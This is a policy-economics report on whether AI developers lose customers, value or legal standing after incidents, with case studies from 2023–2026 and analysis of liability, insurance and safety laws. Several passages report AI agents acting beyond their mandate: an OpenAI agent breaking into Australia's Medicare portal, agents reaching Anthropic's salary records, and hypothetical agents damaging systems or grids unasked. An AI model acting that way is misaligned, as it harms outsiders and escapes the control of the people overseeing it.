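A researcher would have to search for the first public report of each incident, because neither the date in the databases nor the date the harm began is necessarily the day investors found out. Where both dates are known, they are typically 117 days apart.

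Choosing a benchmark is also harder for AI companies than for most others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one of them can move a whole index. Suppose a company's shares fall 10 percent after an incident, and investors who fear new regulation sell other AI shares too, so that the market falls 2 percent. With a β of 1.2, the market model attributes 2.4 points of the company's fall to the market, leaving an abnormal return of only −7.6 percent. Comparing the company with its closest competitors could understate the loss if the threat of regulation lowers their shares too, or overstate it if customers move to them and their shares rise. An index without AI companies would avoid some of these problems.

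The small number of incidents may be the hardest limit to overcome. If a share price typically moves 2 percent a day, a study would need about 370 independent incidents in each group for a gap of half a percentage point to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even then, it would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. Allmendinger and colleagues' sample included 169 harms to society's information, politics and distribution of power, and five companies accounted for about three-quarters of all their matched incidents.

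Adding sales records would therefore help researchers check whether business customers cancelled contracts or moved their work to another developer's model after an incident, much as Johnson and colleagues tracked large customers after accounting fraud.

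## What have AI developers lost after particular incidents?

Only one of seven well-known episodes between 2023 and 2026 coincided with a large measured fall in a developer's market value, and it injured nobody. In February 2023, a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value. After the other six, most of the developers kept growing, and any business they lost because of the episodes is hard to separate from the effects of new products and stronger competitors.

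Consumers reacted most visibly in early 2026, when some Americans deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had agreed to work for the US military. Even then, the app's daily US users fell by only about 3 percent the following month.

| Episode | People harmed or at risk | What changed | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard's factual error, 2023 | Nobody directly | Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value | A rival product from Microsoft |
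| Families' lawsuits over ChatGPT, from 2025 | Mostly users | US share fell, worldwide users rose | Growth of Google's Gemini |
| Intrusion at Anthropic, October 2026 | Customers and employees | No known loss | Small harm, booming demand |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2026 | Mostly outsiders | US share rose, then fell months later | Competition |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Mostly outsiders | No known loss of users | Late disclosure |
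| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Possible targets of weapons and surveillance | Some users left | An existing decline, party politics |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody (Anthropic wanted limits to protect others) | Lost military work, more consumers | New products and marketing |

### A wrong answer, grieving families and leaked contacts

The $100 billion fall was roughly 7 or 8 percent of Alphabet's value, about four times what an ordinary share might move on a typical day. But Le Jeune and colleagues write only that the Bard error "contributed" to it. Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to the new competition as much as to the mistake.

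The public couldn't use Bard yet, so the error had not misled any customers. Investors probably marked Alphabet down because its product looked worse than they had expected and so would sell less. Google stayed in the race, though investors may have feared it would drop out. By May 2026, Bard's successor, Gemini, had 662 million monthly users, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

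The lawsuits against OpenAI concern much worse harm. Families blame ChatGPT for suicides and other injuries among its users. Those users were counterparties, even though many paid nothing. Some victims in similar cases were outsiders. Atherton's list of incidents includes a Montreal web developer's suicide and a California man's suicide attempt, but also a school stabbing in Finland that the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan.

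While the lawsuits were in the news, ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs on app use. But its share had already fallen from 69 percent in January 2025. Gemini's share also rose from about 13 to 25 percent between August and February, helped by Google's control of Android phones and search.

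OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users worldwide in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion in December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Some parents may have removed the app from their children's phones, but that would not show up in totals like these.

In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, had sent AI agents into the company's systems through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not reach their conversations. Customers therefore had reason to worry about their own data, and employees had grounds to complain because the agents also reached salary records.

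A month later, Anthropic's shares began trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. In June it had been worth close to $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The intrusion could have lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, or half a percent of its value in November, and the loss would not be detectable from those two figures. The incident is also a weak test of reputational penalties, because the intruders were researchers and the customer data they reached was not very sensitive.

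### Strangers' photographs and health records

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Most of the victims were not xAI's customers, although some presumably had accounts on X, the social network xAI owned. On January 6, the day Fortune (2026) described the problem, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, more than the $15 billion it had asked for.

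The fundraising is weak evidence of how investors judged the scandal. It had been "in the works for months", according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), so many investors had probably decided before the scandal. The images were widely known by February 2, when SpaceX bought xAI. The reported price was $250 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, up from a $230 billion valuation in the January round. But Musk ran both companies, so an independent buyer might have paid less.

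Grok's share of daily chatbot users in the United States rose during the scandal, from 12 percent in December to a record 15.2 percent in January, as Blacker (2026) reported for Apptopia. The people making the images were Grok's own users, and the product was doing what they asked. As with fraud, a developer can lose business by stopping the misuse. However, there is no evidence on how many people came to Grok for the images, and the app had been growing for months.

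Grok's US daily users did fall later, by 28.2 percent between April and June, according to Apptopia. But people disgusted by the images would probably have left in January or February. Apptopia also found that a growing share of Grok's users were using Claude and ChatGPT, which suggests that competitors drew users away.

The abuse continued despite the publicity. Atherton's list includes users asking Grok in late January to uncover the faces of women and children in photographs from the Jeffrey Epstein files, and a Pennsylvania man accused of using it to make child sexual abuse material in April.

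In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

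For about three months, then, OpenAI's customers could not have reacted because they didn't know. In February the company had reported just over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December it had more than 100 million paying users, according to figures it gave at a press briefing on expanding its personal agents. The Medicare breach evidently didn't stop that growth, but consumer totals are a poor measure of its effects. Organisations that let OpenAI's agents into their own systems had the most to fear, and there are no public figures on how many of them cancelled or postponed contracts.

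### How many people quit ChatGPT?

On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the Friday, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The number of people who left because of the surge depends on how many delete the app on a normal day. If one user in a thousand normally does, only about three more in a thousand deleted it that day.

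ChatGPT's US daily users were down by just 2 percent compared with the previous week. They fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but many people use chatbots for work and take the weekend off. Lee also reports that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17 percent, but the dates given suggest that this compares a Sunday with a Monday.

Monthly figures avoid the weekend problem. The table shows each app's share of US daily users among the top seven chatbot apps, according to Apptopia's briefs.

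| App | January 2026 | February | March | April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 45.3 | 42 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemini | 25.2 | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Grok | 15.2 | 15.3 | 13.5 | not given |
| Claude | 1.5 | about 4 | 10 | 13.1 |

ChatGPT's share of daily users fell by about 3.3 percentage points in March, the month after the deal. It fell by about the same amount in February, when the deal was in place for only the last day or two. The whole market grew by 5 percent in March, according to Apptopia, so ChatGPT's smaller share means it had about 3 percent fewer daily users. The fall in fleet-card sales at BP stations after the Deepwater Horizon spill was close to that, at 4 percent. But the BP figure is relative to similar stations, while ChatGPT's includes some decline that would have happened anyway.

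Between February and March, ChatGPT's net loss of daily users was about a fifth of Claude's net gain. For every 100 daily users of the seven apps in February, ChatGPT had about 42 and Claude 4. In March the total grew to 105, of which ChatGPT had about 41 and Claude between 10 and 11. The number who switched could be larger than these net figures show, because ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8 percent in March and new users may have replaced some of those who left.

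*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a later analysis of Sensor Tower's data, found that many people who deleted ChatGPT seemed to move to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to March 5, but the deletions lasted longer, peaking in the week of March 9 at about three times the usual level. In April they were still 132 percent higher than a year before, down from 413 percent in March, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Part of that increase reflects ChatGPT's growth over the year, since an app with more users also has more deletions.

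Many people who tried Claude also kept ChatGPT. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracked Americans who had a ChatGPT subscription at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those without a Claude subscription still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 72.5 percent of those who had been paying for both. People who already had a replacement left more often, but they had chosen Claude before the Pentagon deal and may have liked it better.

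QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, has published much larger but inconsistent numbers. In March it claimed on its website that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. In a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused 200,000 cancellations and reduced OpenAI's value by $1.5 billion. They also said that 4.5 million people had joined, but the campaign's totals include social media shares, as Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* explains.

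Losing 200,000 subscriptions at $20 a month would cost OpenAI $48 million a year. That is about 0.2 percent of its 2026 revenue target, which Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts at about $30 billion. Even 1.5 million cancellations would cost only 1.2 percent. The supposed $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's value is also about 0.2 percent of the $852 billion valuation that CBS News gave for the company in June.

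Not everyone who left was acting on behalf of outsiders, either. The campaign began in January, before the deal, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a group supporting Donald Trump. It calls for OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and for the company to refuse to let its AI be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Autonomous weapons would mostly threaten outsiders, but an American who objects to surveillance may be worried about their own conversations.

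OpenAI's response also favoured its customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted rushing the deal and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. That promise covers millions of ChatGPT users but not foreigners whom the military might watch or target.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

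The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, penalised the company for trying to protect other people. In January 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop those bans, and it refused a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

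The designation rests on two different laws, and courts have disagreed about it.

- In March, a federal judge blocked the government's ban and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth*.
- In August, a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
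- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk.
- On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department had skipped the required notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

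On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case. The court had not yet decided whether to do so. It has reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

The two sides' accounts in court match the kinds of sanction that Iacobucci distinguishes. The government says it was protecting itself, as a buyer, from a supplier that could change or restrict a product the military relied on. That would be a reputational penalty in the strict sense. Anthropic says the government was deliberately punishing it for disagreeing. The collective action problem that holds private customers back hardly applies to a government, which is a single large buyer and can also use the law to stop its contractors from using a supplier in their work on its systems.

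The theory does not predict that counterparties will protect outsiders, and in this case the customer wanted a product with fewer limits on whom it could harm. If the ruling stands, other developers have a reason not to ask for such limits. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

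Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic. Card payments by about 28 million Americans, analysed by the data firm Indagari, suggest that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. But the steepest rise came between late January and the end of February, so much of it preceded the final break with the Pentagon. New products and viral marketing also contributed, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because by mid-May Indagari's figures showed growth of only about 75 percent since January, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier doubling.

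The reward may also be fading. Claude's daily US users fell by 7 percent in August and were 12.4 percent below their June peak, according to Apptopia. Downloads were 57 percent below their March high. Anthropic's value still more than doubled between June and November, so neither the lost military work nor falling consumer interest visibly damaged the company as a whole.

### What rapid growth can hide

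ChatGPT's weekly users increased by a third between February and December 2026, to 1.2 billion. If the lawsuits, the boycott and the Medicare breach had together reduced its users by 3 percent, it would have had about 1.24 billion without them. Nobody could detect a loss of that size from the totals alone. Economists could estimate BP's losses by comparing its petrol stations with thousands of others, but they have no version of ChatGPT without the scandals to use as a comparison.

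Apps can also lose users quickly for ordinary commercial reasons. Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, lost 84 percent of its US daily users between March and July 2026, and Apptopia doesn't connect the fall with any incident. If Copilot had been involved in a scandal in March, the fall would have looked like a boycott.

Most of the usage figures come from phone apps, which provide almost no information about business customers. If a bank moved all its work to another developer, its original developer would suffer a serious loss, but the number of people who open that developer's app each day would barely change.

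Seven cases also can't show whether developers lose more when they harm customers than when they harm outsiders. If the Bard error counts as harm to customers, the three cases in that group have an average measured loss of $33 billion in market value. If it counts as an embarrassing advertisement that hurt nobody, neither group has any measured loss.

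## What could make harm to outsiders costly for AI developers?

Legal liability is the most direct way to make harm to outsiders costly, because a court can make a developer pay people who never bought anything from it. But a developer can't pay more than it is worth, so for the largest disasters governments would also need safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, and perhaps compulsory insurance. State AI laws in the US so far rely mostly on disclosure and small fines, though a draft bill in Congress would make developers liable to outsiders.

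### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a firm's carelessness does harm H, and the authorities catch the firm with probability p. If they catch it, the firm pays a legal penalty L and suffers a reputational penalty R, so it expects to lose p × (L + R). The firm takes full account of the harm only if that expected loss equals H:

p × (L + R) = H, so L = H/p − R.

If the harm is $30 million and the authorities catch half of all offenders, the total penalty has to be $60 million to make up for the half who get away. If the victims are customers whose distrust costs the firm $20 million, a legal penalty of $40 million is enough. If they are outsiders and no customer leaves, the legal penalty has to be the full $60 million. Wehrly applies the same rule to pollution, saying that legal penalties matter more where reputational penalties are small.

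The formula assumes that customers learn of the harm only when the authorities do, but cheated customers may notice on their own. If they always notice, the firm loses the $20 million every time, so the legal penalty needs to be only (H − R)/p, which is also $20 million. The penalty for harming outsiders should then be three times as large as the one for harming customers.

Iacobucci warns against subtracting the reputational penalty from the fine, because changing the fine can change the reputational penalty too. Suppose obeying a law costs a well-run firm $5 million. If it disobeys, it expects to pay a $2 million fine and lose $4 million of business, because only badly run firms break this law. So it obeys. A regulator who thinks customers already punish offenders enough might scrap the fine. But $4 million of lost business is less than the cost of obeying, so well-run firms stop obeying.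 Once everyone breaks the law, customers can learn little from an offence about which firms are badly run, and the reputational penalty drops to perhaps $2 million. Removing the $2 million fine has then cut the total penalty by $4 million. Regulators don't face this problem when customers ignore harm to outsiders, because there is no reputational penalty to subtract.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the fine. Investigations cost money and fines don't, so since Becker (1968) economists have seen a case for catching few offenders and fining them heavily. If the authorities catch one offender in a hundred, the fine for $30 million of harm has to be $3 billion for the expected fine to equal the harm. Customers also learn from clean records, which Iacobucci gives as a reason to catch more offenders. If half of all firms are good and the authorities catch 10 percent of the bad ones,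 a firm with a clean record has a 53 percent chance of being good. If they catch 90 percent, the chance is 91 percent.

### When the firm can't pay

A firm worth $50 million can't pay a $60 million penalty. To deter a harm H when offenders are caught with probability p, the penalty has to be at least H/p, but a firm can lose no more than its whole worth, W. The authorities therefore have to catch at least H/W of all offenders, which is 60 percent for this firm if the harm is $30 million. If the harm is greater than W, no penalty imposed afterward can be large enough, even if the authorities catch everyone.

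Shavell (1986) analysed this case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. "Judgment proof" is the lawyers' term for a defendant who can't pay. Such a firm can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes, so it spends too little on avoiding harms larger than that. This is why the owners of the $1 trillion developer in the earlier example would refuse to buy a $200 million safeguard against an $8 trillion catastrophe.

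A small developer has even less reason to take care. Lowering the chance of the same catastrophe by one in 10,000 is worth only $100,000 to the owners of a start-up worth $1 billion. Liability therefore deters the richest developers most and does little to deter a small company working with an equally dangerous model.

The threat of prison can deter people whose company has no money left to lose. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). But serious crimes usually require proof that someone acted knowingly or recklessly, which is hard to show when a model does something nobody asked for.

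### Are lawsuits worth what they cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that letting people injured by a defective product sue its maker is often not worth the expense when the victims are buyers. On average, moving a dollar to a victim this way takes more than a dollar in legal expenses. They also point out that victims often already receive money from their own insurers, and that research has not found that liability significantly improves product safety. They think this may be because firms have other reasons to make products safe, because sales are likely to fall if products harm consumers and regulators often set standards. They conclude that liability may still be desirable for products where market forces and regulation are weak.

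Zipursky and Goldberg replied that the evidence comes nowhere near showing that liability adds nothing to safety, and that Polinsky and Shavell had ignored other benefits of letting injured people sue. The first objection seems right, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, as the small samples in the reputation studies also illustrate. But Polinsky and Shavell's argument requires only that liability's safety benefit be worth less than the legal bills, and that might be true for a product whose buyers can easily leave.

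Polinsky and Shavell's argument about market forces doesn't extend to strangers, and they themselves contrast product liability with liability to strangers. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, or a pensioner cheated by a cloned voice, isn't a customer who can stop buying from the firm. Their points about insurance and legal costs do apply, because a stranger may also have insurance and lawyers cost just as much. If strangers win $30 million and the lawsuits cost another $30 million, liability has to prevent a good deal of harm to be worthwhile. It is more likely to do so when the victims are strangers, since customers have not already pushed the firm to prevent that harm.

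Making developers liable for harm to outsiders also makes prices reflect that harm. Suppose an AI agent costs its user $20 a month and does an average of $5 of damage a month to other people. Someone who values it at $22 a month will buy it, even though its total cost is $25. If the developer has to pay for the damage and raises the price to $25, that person will stop buying it. When the damage falls on users instead, those who know about the risk already count it as part of the price.

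### What would an injured stranger have to prove?

In the United States, it is unclear whether liability law would make harm to outsiders costly for AI developers. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But legal experts doubt that this law is strong enough, and courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. Courts also have not settled how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user, who both shape what a model does.

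Under ordinary negligence rules, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Under strict liability, the victim still has to show that the model caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Courts have long applied strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

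The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants to treat the most powerful AI models in the same way. Its model bill, described in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make their developers strictly liable for harm above any of these thresholds:

- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

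A developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by versions others made from it.

The bill would also void contract clauses that require a developer's business customers to cover whatever a court orders the developer to pay. Under such a clause, the developer loses nothing, however large the award, if the customer can afford to cover it. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that build on their models and have little ability to test or fix them.

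The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives have published as a discussion draft, would cover quite different harms from the previous proposal. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Harm to outsiders | SAFE AI Act draft | Future of Life Institute's bill |
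| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent breaks into a stranger's system unasked and does $10 million of damage | Covered | Too small |
| A fraudster uses a model to steal $10 million | Probably not covered, because the model did what its user wanted | Too small |
| A terrorist uses a model to help make a weapon that kills 1,000 people | Probably not covered, for the same reason | Covered |
| An agent shuts down a power grid unasked | Covered | Covered |

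Neither would do much about ordinary fraud and deepfakes, although about 40 percent of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined involved malicious use of AI. Making developers pay for all misuse would be hard to justify, since they can't foresee every crime, and a telephone company doesn't pay for scams carried out over its lines. A negligence rule could fit these cases better, since a developer would pay if it had ignored repeated reports of fraudulent accounts but not if it had closed them promptly.

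Several other American proposals would help victims sue.

- The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan published in draft, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would be liable for defective design and failure to warn, so victims would still have to find the defect.
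- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would repeal Section 230, the law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what users post, after two years, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains.

The European Union has gone further in making defects easier for victims to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to apply from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. Bystanders, as well as buyers, can claim compensation. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as money sent to a fraudster.

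### Would liability hold back useful AI?

Critics of strict liability worry most about its effect on innovation. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system whose benefits to society exceed its harms should still be worth building.

Making developers pay for all the harm their systems do could lead them to withdraw systems that do more good than harm, because developers receive only part of the value they create. Suppose a medical AI system brings patients and hospitals $10 billion of benefits, does $3 billion of harm to strangers and earns its developer $2 billion. A developer that had to pay for all of the harm would withdraw the system, and society would lose $7 billion in net benefits. Makers of new drugs and safer cars also receive only part of the value they create, though, and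 governments usually respond by subsidising research instead of exempting them from liability for injuries. The case against full liability is stronger if courts blame developers for harm that their systems did not cause.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information such as how they trained and tested their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, and these professionals would remain liable to their clients. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed it but noted a loophole that would let a company keep its specifications secret if it accepted liability.

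### Making developers pay for near misses

A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay full damages for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the risk that nobody could have paid for after a disaster.

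In the earlier example, the safeguard was worth $800 million to the world but only $100 million to the developer's owners, so the punitive damages have to supply the missing $700 million. Suppose the safeguard would also prevent a minor accident that has a one in ten chance of happening and would do $50 million of damage. If a court would order the developer to pay an extra $7 billion after that accident, the expected payment is $700 million, and the safeguard is clearly worth buying for $200 million.

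However, the extra damages are 140 times the harm actually done, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. Congress or the states might get around this with fines for dangerous conduct, but someone would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. If the court thought the chance was one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the right award would be $700 million.

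Despite this problem, the proposal has the advantage that developers would pay while they were still solvent and could still change how they worked. The LawAI commentary similarly argues that labs should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely.

### What insurance can and can't do

Compulsory insurance could also make developers pay before a disaster. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover before a developer can release a powerful model. The annual premium would be about $10 million for a careful developer with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing that much damage, and about $50 million for a careless one with a one in 200 chance. The careless developer could save $40 million a year by becoming as careful as the other, even if it is too small to pay the damages itself.

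The careless developer would not buy such a policy voluntarily. If it is worth $1 billion, a disaster can cost its owners at most that much, or $5 million a year on average. The $50 million premium would mainly protect other people. Liability insurance therefore has to be compulsory where the possible harm is much larger than the firm's value.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks, because they have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A small company whose policy contains such an exclusion may have no cover if a chatbot it uses injures someone, and may be unable to pay the damages itself.

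Insurance also cannot fully cover the largest disasters. A $10 billion policy would leave victims of a $1 billion start-up much better off, but it would pay for only about 0.125 percent of an $8 trillion catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute warns that a failure of frontier AI could do more damage than any insurer can absorb.

### Rules that apply before anyone gets hurt

Developers have to obey safety rules before any disaster happens, so the rules don't depend on whether a developer could pay for one. Regulators can stop an unsafe release without waiting for a victim to sue. But regulators have to know which precautions work, and developers usually know more about that. The LawAI commentary adds that a developer may focus on meeting the formal requirements instead of making its system safe.

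The table compares what three existing laws and the SAFE AI Act draft would require of the companies that train the most powerful models.

| Law | Main duties | Largest penalty | New right for outsiders to claim damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
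| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | No |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet government safety standards, accept government evaluators, report incidents | Civil penalties | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |

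(The deadlines for the two state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026. The European duties and fines are those for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.)

A $1 million fine is small for these companies. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer that could save $200 million by ignoring its own safety framework would still save money unless California found at least 200 violations. The European Commission's largest fine would be 3 percent of revenue, or $900 million for OpenAI if it meets its 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion. With a fine that large, skipping a $200 million safeguard would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught passed 22 percent. Actual fines may be much lower.

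The state laws may do more good by revealing incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that the bill version of SB 53 would have required developers to report incidents to the state attorney general. A company that has to report within days is more likely to face a lawsuit or worried customers than one that can keep quiet. The reporting rules therefore raise p in the penalty formula, so the same fines and court awards deter more. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

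The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used or released them. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of three serious bills in Congress. Of the other two, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE would also let states adopt stronger protections. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

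A coalition of campaign groups had asked the Senate for much of this in September. In a letter published by ARI (2026), one of its members, the coalition argued that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards and called for compulsory independent audits. The Senate draft under discussion that month included a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

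The threshold for blocking a model determines which outsiders the law protects. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A high threshold is reasonable for a power as drastic as banning a product, but most of the harm to outsiders recorded so far is well below this one, so those victims would have to rely on lawsuits.

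Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could also make harm to outsiders financially material by holding companies to account for it, and so bring that harm into securities filings.

### Pressure from staff, investors and business customers

Employees can penalize a developer for harming outsiders even if ordinary customers don't. They may demand more pay from a developer they consider reckless, and they know about dangers that regulators can't see. California's law protects some employees who report these dangers, which further raises the chance of detection. But employees who own shares also have a reason to stay quiet.

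Investors who own shares in almost every large company bear some of the harm that one company does to others. Suppose an index fund owns 5 percent of an AI developer and 5 percent of every other listed company. Better security would cost the developer $1 billion and spare the other companies $2 billion in damage from the developer's AI agents. The fund would lose $50 million on its shares in the developer and gain $100 million on the rest, so it should vote for better security. It has no such financial reason to care about people whose losses don't affect a listed company, such as most victims of deepfakes.

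Business customers probably have the most influence over AI developers, and they mostly use it to protect themselves. But if a bank has to pay for damage that its AI agents do to strangers, it will prefer a model that is less likely to cause such damage, and a developer whose model has harmed outsiders will find it harder to sell. The law would then create a reputational penalty where there was none. The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt businesses that deploy AI from its new liability. This is fair to small companies that can't inspect the models they use, but it adds no pressure on business customers to choose safer models. Dividing liability between the developer and a large business customer would add some, but it would also lead to more lawsuits about who was to blame.
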